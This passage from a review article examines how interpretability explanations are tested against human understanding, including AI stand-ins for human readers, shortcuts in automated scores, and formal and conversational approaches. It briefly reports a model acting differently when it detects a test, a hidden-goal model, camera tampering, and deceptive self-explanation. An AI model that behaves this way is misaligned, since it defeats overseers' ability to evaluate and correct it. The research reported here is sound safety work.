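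The PatchLens group rated their own understanding at 3.45 out of 5, and the Transformer Explainer group rated theirs at 3.30. These ratings didn't follow the same pattern as the groups' scores, although this difference too could be due to chance. PatchLens users also found the work less mentally demanding, with a median rating of 7 out of 10 compared with 8. They were far more likely to experiment, with 21 of 32 writing at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users.

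The questions covered general facts about language models, such as that they produce text one token at a time. None required people to interpret a particular unit or circuit, so even clearly better scores with PatchLens wouldn't have shown that its users could do this. A single experiment on the model also supports only a narrow conclusion. If copying one piece of activity changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that activity was enough to change this answer, but the model may store the same information elsewhere or use a different part for another prompt. The display doesn't make this limit obvious.

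Philosophy students had trouble with the same limit in a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran before designing PatchLens. Thirteen students looked at a language model's internal state layer by layer, and nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting in their own prompts. One student gave the model pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the model settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This may have been a trace of a gender stereotype, but it was one prompt, and the student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions".

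## Using AI models in place of human readers

Testing every unit of a network on people would cost too much. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing about 7,000 units of the image classifier GoogLeNet would cost $25,000. At that rate, testing all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model from OpenAI, would cost about $1.1 million, and current models are far larger. Many researchers therefore use an AI model or a formula in place of human readers.

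An AI model can replace human readers in measuring accessibility only if its results match theirs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, call human evaluation the gold standard and accept AI evaluators only insofar as their judgements correlate strongly with people's. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Even perfectly correlated scores may not be equal, since a model that rated every unit 20 points lower than people did would still have a correlation of 1.

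### A formula that takes the image test

Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tried to use simple measures of a unit's activity to predict how well people would understand it. They expected units to be easier to understand if their activity peaked in one small area of the image, or if they were rarely active. Neither property was meaningfully related to people's scores, so sparsity was a poor proxy for accessibility in this study.

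Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, instead had a formula take the same test as the people. It has to decide which of two new images, *q*⁺ and *q*⁻, belongs with the unit's strongly activating images, *E*⁺, and not with the weakly activating ones, *E*⁻. Their Machine Interpretability Score does this in four steps:

1. DreamSim, a program that rates how alike two images look, compares each new image with every image in both sets.
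2. The formula averages these ratings to get *s*(*q*, *E*), the similarity of an image to a set.
3. It calculates how much closer each new image is to the strong set than to the weak one.
4. It turns the difference between these two results into a probability, *p*, of choosing correctly.

Δ₊ = *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)

Δ₋ = *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻)

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)))

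The unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 pairs of new images. Suppose *q*⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong set and 0.3 to the weak set, while *q*⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ₊ is 0.3, Δ₋ is −0.1 and their difference is 0.4. If α is 6, *p* is 0.92.

The researchers used people's results for 5% of the tested units to set α, which controls the confidence of the formula's output. DreamSim also reflects human perception because its developers trained it to match people's judgements of which images look alike.

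People had already taken the test on 767 units from nine models, with about 30 answers per unit. The formula's scores for these units correlated with people's at 0.80. Even a perfect stand-in would have reached only about 0.82, because 30 answers give an imprecise estimate of how hard a unit is. If people in general would get a unit right 80% of the time, a sample of 30 answers would typically be off by about seven percentage points. Averaging over each model's tested units removes most of this noise, and the correlation between model averages was 0.98. That figure comes from only nine models, some of which the researchers tested in more than one setting.

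The researchers then used the formula to predict people's accuracy before collecting any answers. In GoogLeNet and another image classifier, ResNet-50, they picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units that nobody had tested. They predicted that people would be right 99% of the time on the highest-scoring units, and 63% (GoogLeNet) or 59% (ResNet-50) of the time on the lowest-scoring ones. When 236 people took the test, they did best on the highest-scoring units and worst on the lowest-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. Their accuracy was also close to the predictions.

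Zimmermann and colleagues used the formula to score more than 70 million units in 835 image models. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over $1 billion. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50, its score jumped during the first pass through the data and then slowly fell as its accuracy improved. These findings depend on the formula working equally well on the hundreds of models that nobody has tested with people.

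*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also computes how clearly a unit's example images share a theme and whether the unit mixes several themes. Its user studies compare these measures with people's perceptions.

### Predicting activity from a description

Researchers studying language models usually replace the human reader with another language model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL. They then gave GPT-4 only the description and had it predict the neuron's activity on each token of some text. They scored each description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

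The table shows an invented neuron's activity on a five-word text, with the predictions that might follow from two descriptions.

| | We | left | early | for | Paris | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | |
| Predicted from "names of cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.97 |
| Predicted from "words about time" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −0.32 |

*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's summary of the same project, reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly. A neuron may score low because GPT-4 described it badly, because GPT-4 predicted badly from a good description, or because the neuron has no short description. OpenAI found that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than human-written ones, so poor descriptions were at least part of the problem.

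High scores can also mislead. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons as a claim that the neuron responds to all texts about a concept and to no others. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect their descriptions implied.

Predicting a number for every token is expensive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two cheaper tests, in which an AI model reads a description and answers yes or no:

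- Detection: does this passage contain anything that activates the feature?
- Fuzzing: are the highlighted tokens in this passage the ones that activate the feature?

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts the saving from detection and freely available AI models at about 150-fold.

### Finding the odd one out

A feature may be easy to understand and still score badly because its description is poor. Paulo and Belrose avoided this problem with an intruder test that uses no description. The reader sees five short passages and has to pick the intruder, the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four activate it to a similar degree. The activating tokens are highlighted in those four, and random tokens are highlighted in the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

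Paulo and Belrose were the human readers, and they tested 56 features from SmolLM2, a very small language model. They were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the passages came from the top of the feature's range of activity. Claude Sonnet 3.5 took the same test. The table shows how closely its scores and those from other automated tests correlated with the human intruder scores.

| Automated test | Correlation with human intruder scores |
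|---|---|
| Intruder test, with Claude as the reader | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Comparing passages with a small text-similarity model | 0.48 |

The text-similarity test works much like the Machine Interpretability Score but was far less successful. Paulo and Belrose think this is because it compares whole passages and gives too little weight to the highlighted tokens, which often matter most.

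Claude did the same task as the people, while fuzzing and detection also depend on the quality of a written description, so their lower figures don't show that AI models are bad at those tests. To find out how well AI models can replace people in fuzzing, researchers would need to have people do it too. The sample of 56 features was also small, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.74 to 0.90 for Claude, 0.52 to 0.81 for fuzzing and 0.27 to 0.67 for detection.

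In a separate comparison on 40 features, the two human readers' scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated about as well with one reader's (0.86) but less well with the other's (0.69).

### Checking descriptions with paid workers

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, compared automated and human rankings of five methods for describing neurons in image classifiers. Online workers read a neuron's description, such as "lizard", and marked which images showed it. The researchers measured how well these marks correlated with the neuron's activity across all images. Earlier studies had usually asked people only whether a description fitted the images that activated the neuron most strongly.

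Paying three workers to label every image for one description would have cost about $600. To reduce this cost, Oikarinen and colleagues showed workers only the most informative images, which they chose with SigLIP, an AI model that estimates whether an image matches a phrase. They also developed a method for combining workers' answers that accounts for errors, since about 13% of the answers were wrong. They estimate that these changes cut the cost of the whole study from $108,000 to $720. Using AI to choose the images, rather than to label them, can therefore make some tests with people affordable.

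The table compares scores based on SigLIP's labels with those based on the workers' labels. The vision transformer is an image classifier with a newer design than ResNet-50.

| Description method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, workers | Vision transformer, SigLIP | Vision transformer, workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
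| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.094 |

The rankings based on SigLIP's labels and the workers' labels are identical for the vision transformer. For ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect ranks fourth by SigLIP's labels and second by the workers'. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the order as stable, and this difference could be due to chance because the margins of error are wide.

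The winning method also uses SigLIP to create its descriptions, which may have inflated its scores when SigLIP was used to grade them. On the vision transformer, the method came first with both sets of labels, but its lead over the second-best method was 0.112 with SigLIP's labels and only 0.028 with the workers'.

### AI judges and AI observers

Some researchers describe their systems' output as understandable to humans based on AI models' judgments. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, present Obj-Disco, which describes in words the objectives that a language model's training rewards, such as longer answers. They call an objective "human-interpretable" if someone who read its description would give the model's answers nearly the same scores as the system does. But the system's scores come from an AI judge, and a group of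 AI models takes the place of the human reader, so an objective can pass without any person reading its description.

Chen and colleagues ran two tests with people. In one, people saw examples of how a model's answers had changed during training and chose which of four objectives the examples illustrated. They were right 39.9% of the time with examples that Obj-Disco had selected and 25.5% of the time with random ones, when guessing would give 25%. In the other test, people saw an answer from the original model and picked the most similar of four answers from other models. They picked the one from a model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the next-best method. Neither test compared people's scores with the AI judges' scores.

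AI models can also take the reader's place in prediction tests. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used them to test the explanations that 18 language models wrote for their own answers. In one kind of question, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. Five other AI models, the observers, then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers took the similar cases from real datasets, so that the changes would be realistic, and used 7,000 pairs of cases in all. They calculated:

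normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The numerator is what Barez and colleagues call explanation utility, measured with AI observers instead of people. Dividing it by the room for improvement helps compare models that are easy to predict with models that are hard to predict. If observers were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the result would be 9/30, or 30%.

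The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points. But between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and gave an easily understood explanation, that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which contradicted that explanation.

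Mayne and colleagues treat the gain as a measure of faithfulness, since a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model. To test this, they replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced gains only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger. The substitutes achieved roughly 90% of the original gain, although the models that wrote them had no access to the first model's reasoning. Most of the benefit may therefore come from a sensible argument for the answer, and only a small part from information specific to the model being explained.

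Mayne and colleagues note that more capable observers might learn more from the same explanations, so their results don't show how much people would gain. In Hong and Roth's study, which used different questions, 28 volunteers improved by only two points.

An AI judge can also rate how legible a model's written reasoning is. Like a reader's answers to a questionnaire, this rating is an opinion about clarity and doesn't test understanding. An AI judge might also find abbreviations or jumps in logic clearer than a person would. A prediction test at least checks whether the observer can use the reasoning. Mayne and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion when observers read the models' reasoning instead of the explanations written for users.

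### Stand-ins that know more than the reader

An AI model may be able to use an explanation that the intended reader can't. It could apply a rule with 40 conditions in seconds, or follow the helix account of addition. If developers used the model's score to decide whether an explanation was clear enough, they might give people explanations that only an AI model or a specialist could use.

Paulo and Belrose offer some evidence against this worry. In their intruder test, people mostly found features easier to interpret than Claude did, which they say suggests that AI models weren't relying on convoluted patterns that people couldn't see. However, the human participants were the researchers who designed the test, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 is much weaker than current models. A newer model might find patterns that even those researchers would miss, and ordinary readers might already do worse than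 Claude.

Using a weaker model in place of human readers doesn't solve the problem. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B failed on many features that people understood. It was right only 27% of the time on the intruder test, and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with people's scores.

AI judges may also agree with each other for reasons unrelated to how people judge. In the intruder study, the four larger models' scores had correlations of 0.85 to 0.91 with one another, but 0.77 to 0.84 with people's scores. Part of this gap is probably noise, because people answered only 10 to 20 questions per feature and the models answered 100. But a panel of AI judges, like the one in Obj-Disco, can't correct for mistakes that all the judges make.

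### Where anyone has checked the stand-ins

Researchers can compare an AI stand-in with people only on tasks that people can do in a reasonable time. If people find most of the tested units fairly easy, close agreement between the stand-in and people may not hold for harder units. People were right about 80% of the time on the units that Zimmermann and colleagues used to check their formula.

The follow-up experiment partly answers this objection because it deliberately included the units that the formula rated hardest, and people did badly on them, as predicted. Paulo and Belrose's sample also included difficult features, and people scored below 30% on about one in seven of the features sampled. These checks show that a stand-in can identify units and features that are hard for people.

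These tests cover only a narrow range of tasks, though. The Machine Interpretability Score uses the most extreme images, as the easy version of the human test did. People's accuracy fell steeply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme images, so a high score doesn't mean people understand the unit's ordinary activity. The intruder test covers weaker activity, but only for one feature at a time. Neither test shows whether an AI model can predict how well people would understand a circuit with dozens of parts.

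The comparisons between AI models and human readers also involved few kinds of people, mainly online workers and researchers. An AI model that gives each explanation one score can't represent both a data scientist and a social worker who read it differently. To measure accessibility for social workers, researchers would need to check the model's scores against results from social workers.

### When the score becomes the target

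Zimmermann and colleagues hope that developers will eventually train networks to get high interpretability scores. Mayne and colleagues likewise suggest using their gain as a training incentive. But this training could raise the scores without making anything clearer to people. A network might learn units whose images DreamSim rates as similar but a person would not, or a model might learn to explain itself in wording that only AI observers pick up on.

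Choosing the best and worst of many units is a mild form of this pressure, and the Machine Interpretability Score held up under it in the experiment with 236 people. Training is a much stronger test because it can change the units as well as choose among them. The obvious safeguard is to test the results on new people after training.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, describes a shortcut that training could exploit. Neuronpedia, the public catalogue of features, stores the results of fuzzing tests on GPT-2 small. Most of the passages that activate a feature are 17 tokens long, with the strongest activity on the ninth token. The highlighting almost always covers the ninth token in these passages, but almost never in the false examples.

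Chen wrote a rule that answers "yes" whenever the highlighting covers the ninth token, without using the feature's description. Over 500 features, the rule was 97.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for the AI models that had read the descriptions. These figures give equal weight to true and false examples, so guessing would score 50%. Neuronpedia hadn't stored the highlights, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. Even if the highlights in the false examples had been in random places, the rule would have scored 88.0%.

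This doesn't show that the AI models used the shortcut. In the few cases where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, the models rarely made the same mistake. But training on such data encourages shortcuts. When Chen trained a small model to predict features' activity on Neuronpedia's passages, a version that never saw descriptions did 83% as well as the full version.

Better test data can remove this shortcut. Chen cut ordinary text at random points, so that the strongest activity could fall anywhere. A commercial AI model called Jev then predicted features' activity with a correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, so its predictions depended on the descriptions. Chen recommends reporting every automated score next to the best score that can be achieved by a rule that doesn't use the explanation.

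### Scores for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether automated scores depend on what a network has learned. An untrained network's internal numbers are random, so it has learned nothing about language. If its features scored as well as a trained network's, a high score couldn't be evidence that researchers had found something the network learned.

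The researchers used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each:

| Version | How it differs from the normal model |
|---|---|
| Trained | It doesn't |
| Fully randomised | Random values replace all the learned numbers |
| Partly randomised | The same, but the numbers that represent words at the input and output stay |
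| Untrained | The model as it was before training began |
| Control | The trained model, with random noise in place of each input word |

They trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of each version and randomly sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature and then did the fuzzing test. The score was the chance that Llama would rate a correctly highlighted passage above an incorrectly highlighted one, so guessing would score 0.5.

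In the largest model, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the two versions was clearer in the smallest models. Other common measures of autoencoder quality, such as how accurately the autoencoder reproduces the network's activity, also often failed to distinguish trained networks from randomised ones.

A random network can still have understandable features because its input is real text. If a word always enters the network as the same set of numbers, it produces a similar pattern of activity each time, even after random calculations. An autoencoder can pick out that pattern, and an AI model can correctly describe it as responding to that word. The control has no such patterns because each word enters as different noise every time.

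The automated score may therefore measure accessibility correctly. "Responds to the word *the*" is easy for anyone to understand, and it can be true of a feature in a random network. But a high score doesn't show that the feature reveals something important about how a trained model works. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores don't show whether autoencoders find anything of interest in trained networks.

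The researchers did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. They measured whether each feature's activity was concentrated on one token or spread over many. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random networks, they mostly still responded to one or a few. This measure is only a rough guide to abstractness, since a feature that responds to many unrelated words would also look abstract.

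The result may not apply to every network. Heap and colleagues tested one family of models and used one AI model to write and score the descriptions. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that automated scores did distinguish trained one-layer networks from random ones.

But other measures have produced similar results. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that its new method raised interpretability scores even for randomly generated numbers, so comparing the raw scores would have greatly exaggerated the improvement. An untrained ResNet-50 also had a Machine Interpretability Score well above chance. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely scoring a random network alongside the trained one, which takes little extra work because the test needs no human readers.

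## Whether human understanding should be the aim

Researchers use AI in place of human readers because people are slow and expensive to test. Some go further and ask whether explanations need human readers at all. If only a program will use an explanation, there is no need to measure how readable it is to people.

### The people who decide

People decide whether to release a model, follow its advice or correct it. The best argument for helping them understand it is that they often have relevant knowledge that an automated check of the explanation doesn't use. For example, the pneumonia model's rule that asthma lowers the risk of death was true of the hospital records, so checking it against those records would have confirmed it. A doctor who could read the rule would know it was dangerous, because asthma patients' risk was lower only as a result of hospitals treating them faster.

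Barez and colleagues want to keep people involved even when AI models write the explanations. An AI model that explains one kind of feature incorrectly may repeat the mistake for every such feature, and its reports can look thorough when they are incomplete. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample, such as 5% of the explanations, without knowing which ones the automatic checks flagged. The review would reveal common errors but could easily miss rare ones. If 10 out of 10,000 explanations are dangerously wrong, a 5% sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of them.

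These arguments show that people need to understand something about a model, but not that they need to understand its whole mechanism. The doctor needs to know the asthma rule but not the arithmetic behind it. Readable explanations also don't always help. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw a model's workings often corrected its mistake less than people who didn't. People can also rely on a result without following the steps that produced it if they trust the procedure that checked it, as an accountant relies on a calculator without redoing its long division.

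### Explanations for machines

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, has proposed a way to check explanations of neural networks without human readers. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that finding a human-comprehensible explanation is probably "a significantly higher bar" than finding any explanation at all. The plan it describes has three parts:

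1. Define "explanation" precisely enough for a program to check one. ARC's candidate is a heuristic argument, which is like a proof but can rest on plausible assumptions.
2. Search for explanations of a model's important behaviours.
3. Check whether each new instance of a behaviour happens for the reason that the explanation gives.

Suppose a model predicts what a camera will show, and people use its predictions to choose actions that keep someone safe. The model often predicts a smiling face, usually because it predicts that a person will be in front of the camera. But it might instead predict that someone will tamper with the camera so that it shows a picture of a face. The predicted image is the same in both cases, so people couldn't tell them apart by looking at it.

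A formal explanation would show how the model's representation of a person leads it to predict a face in ordinary cases. Whenever the model later predicted a face, a program would check whether the same explanation applied and raise an alarm if it didn't. Nobody would have to read the explanation, which could be enormous. ARC suggests that explaining why OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 associates "happy" with "smile" might take up to 175 billion numbers, as many as the model itself contains.

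A second program, the verifier, would check that the explanation was valid. People would still have to choose which behaviours to explain, make sure that the ordinary cases were ordinary, and respond to alarms. An alarm would mean only that the model had reached its prediction in a different way from usual, which could have a harmless cause. People would also have to be satisfied with the definition of an explanation, because the verifier could only apply the definition they gave it. But they could settle that once instead of reading every explanation.

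The main objection is that nobody knows whether a program could find these explanations in a reasonable time, which ARC calls the plan's main technical risk. If explanations were always smaller than models, developers might be able to find them during training with a similar amount of computing power. But ARC gives a counterexample, the Game of Life, in which simple rules determine which squares on a grid are on or off. The rules take up perhaps 200 bits, yet the only explanation for some regularity on the grid might be a particular pattern of 250 squares.

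ARC replies that such a pattern affects the grid noticeably only if it often appears by chance. A program that searched as many random grids as the game produces should therefore find it too. This makes the search plausible, but ARC says it has neither a strong argument that it would always work nor a convincing counterexample.

If the search fails, readable explanations of the same behaviours may also be impossible, because they would have to meet an extra requirement. This isn't certain, because an explanation that satisfies people might not count as a valid formal argument.

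Researchers have already used programs to check explanations of small models. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a method called compact proofs, which turns an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. An explanation is better if this minimum is closer to the model's real accuracy, or if the proof takes less computation.

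For the loan model with 30 yes/no inputs, the simplest proof would require running the model on all 1,073,741,824 possible applicants. If an explanation allowed the program to prove that 27 of the inputs never matter, only eight cases would be left to check. This saving shows that the explanation captures something true about the model, even if nobody reads the explanation. However, researchers don't yet know how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

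Explanations could also be written for AI agents. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) presents models designed to be easy for language models to interpret. These models' scores on the paper's interpretability tests correlated strongly with performance on later tasks. But language models also took the tests, and according to the paper, it is unclear how well the scores reflect what people would understand.

### Judging methods by results

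In 2025, Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and colleagues proposed another approach, which Barez and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability. Researchers choose concrete tasks that they can study on current models and that should help make future models safe. They then use whatever methods work best, even ones that don't involve a model's internals.

Barez and colleagues give two examples. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognised signs that it was being tested. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity that they could use to suppress this awareness and see how the model behaved without it, though they didn't fully explain how the awareness worked. In the other, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and several teams tried to discover it, which let the researchers compare the teams' methods.

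The best argument for this approach is that researchers can learn from a task that they are wrong. People often overrate their own understanding, and an explanation can be convincing but false. If a team has to find a model's hidden goal and names the wrong one, it has clearly failed, even if its diagrams are persuasive.

A team can succeed at a task without understanding the model. Suppose two teams each halve the number of good applicants that a loan model refuses. One finds that the model is misreading a field on the application form and fixes it, while the other retrains the model on more data. They get the same score, but only the first team can say what was wrong. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) consider the ability to improve a model concrete evidence of understanding, but acknowledge the objection that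 such a test may measure only the improvement.

Success in controlling a model is better evidence of understanding if a simpler method couldn't have achieved it. Barez and colleagues note that prompting (giving a model written instructions) often controls its behaviour better than changing its internals. A method based on an explanation should therefore have to beat prompting before its success counts as evidence for the explanation.

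The result should also hold in new conditions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that researchers had linked to a model's refusals in chat conversations, but the finding didn't carry over to ordinary web text. It also gives the example of a translation model whose training data contains only male doctors. A neuron might represent "doctor" or "male", and the training data can't show which. Turning the neuron down could fix the translations in that data in either case, but researchers would need to know which concept it represents to predict the effect on a sentence about a male nurse.

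Whether a task measures understanding depends on what it requires. People have to learn something about a model to discover its hidden goal, but they can reduce its errors without doing so. Even a team that finds the hidden goal may not know how the model pursues it.

Researchers who want a complete account of a model's mechanisms object that partial knowledge can't rule out hidden failures. According to Barez and colleagues, Gao (2025) defends this more ambitious aim but accepts that current tools fall far short of it. The pragmatic approach can produce useful results sooner, but finding one hidden goal doesn't show that a model has no others.

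### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Another approach is to keep human understanding as the aim but choose different readers or teach them differently. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach leading chess players concepts from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any person.

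The researchers treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones, and looked for a direction *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied this condition:

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is AlphaZero's activity at step *t* of the preferred continuation, and *z*ₜ⁻ is its activity at the same step of a worse one. The concept must therefore be at least as strong at each step of the plan AlphaZero chose as at the same step of the plan it rejected. The inequality is reversed for concepts that a plan avoids.

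To select the concepts that were useful for teaching, the researchers trained earlier, weaker versions of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then tested them on new positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because these didn't fit AlphaZero's games better than they fit games between people, which left fewer than 2% of the original concepts.

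Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
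|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One of the concepts involved making small improvements that prepare for an unusual sacrifice. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which tempted the opponent to attack it with a pawn. AlphaZero then moved the bishop back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance had weakened the opponent's king, which later made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's play, and two afterwards.

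Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But if each concept counts as one observation, these rises and falls imply a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published figure suggests.

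The study also had no human control group. The grandmasters may have learned only that AlphaZero tends to play surprising moves, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They had a better comparison for the AI students, some of which trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved less. They could have similarly shown some grandmasters AlphaZero's play in positions unrelated to the concept.

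The scores may also underestimate what the players understood. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that in the final stage grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one. They may have understood AlphaZero's plan but preferred their own.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It suggests that a person can learn something from a model's internals even when nobody can describe it well in words. But the participants were among the best chess players in the world, chosen because the researchers expected only such experts to be able to learn these concepts. The results don't show that a club player could learn them from the same puzzles.

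### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters could learn from puzzles because they already knew chess extremely well. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will generally need new words to understand AI models. A model's idea of a good answer may differ from a person's, and calling both "good" hides the difference. A new word would remind people not to assume the two are the same. They could also use it in sentences, which they can't do with a list of neurons.

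Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent that word. They train on requests that contain the word, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The model's behaviour therefore doesn't change when nobody uses the word.

Researchers taught Gemma, a language model from Google, a new word for the human idea of variety. Without it, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9. After 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of having found a randomly chosen number, while truly random guessing would have a 69% chance after just ten. Using the new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

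Another new word stood for answers that Gemma itself rates as good. The researchers had Gemma score several of its answers to each request, then trained the word on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma's average score for its answers was 3.8 out of 5 when the researchers asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. When the request was for a tiramisu recipe, the first wording produced an enthusiastic recipe and the second produced a refusal, which Gemma often scored lowest.

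Someone who saw these examples might learn something about how Gemma judges answers, but none of the experiments tested whether people could learn what a new word meant. Hewitt and colleagues count a word as successful if people can use it to communicate something useful, such as what kind of answer they want. People could do this without understanding the word, just as they can use a button without knowing how it works. To test their understanding, researchers could ask people to predict which of two new answers Gemma would score higher.

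Critics could also say that existing words are enough if people write longer descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues reply that we could describe a house every time we mentioned one, but we would then struggle to form ideas like "houseboat". This is a good reason to name concepts that people will use often, but for a concept they will meet only once, learning a new word may take more effort than reading a long description.

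### Explanation through conversation

Kim and colleagues propose that a model should explain itself in conversation, much as a teacher would. They call this agentic interpretability. The model works out what the user knows and misunderstands, and offers help without waiting for the right question. A loan applicant and a data scientist could then get different explanations of the same decision. If accessibility depends on the reader, this approach is better suited to achieving it than any fixed text.

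However, the explanation comes from the model that people are trying to understand. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often don't know why they behave as they do, and that a deceptive model could mislead the user. They therefore think examining a model's internals may be better for high-stakes safety work. A model that adapts to its user could also become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Herman had the same worry about explanations that match people's expectations.

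One possible safeguard is to change a model's internals while asking it to explain what is happening. Kim and colleagues, who propose this, compare it to surgeons talking to a patient during brain surgery. If the model said a part had no effect on its answer, but disabling that part changed the answer, researchers would know the explanation was wrong. Kim and colleagues don't report an experiment on this.

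Conversations are also hard to evaluate because the user's replies help determine the explanation, so two people who start with the same question may read very different things. Kim and colleagues suggest testing users after the conversation to see whether they can predict the model's behaviour on new examples. They also suggest using AI models in place of users during development, but their ultimate aim is to teach people.

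### Whether a good explanation needs a reader

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a good explanation largely without mentioning readers. They want researchers to have clear reasons for preferring one explanation to another. In one case, two research groups explained the same model in ways that both appeared valid but contradicted each other.

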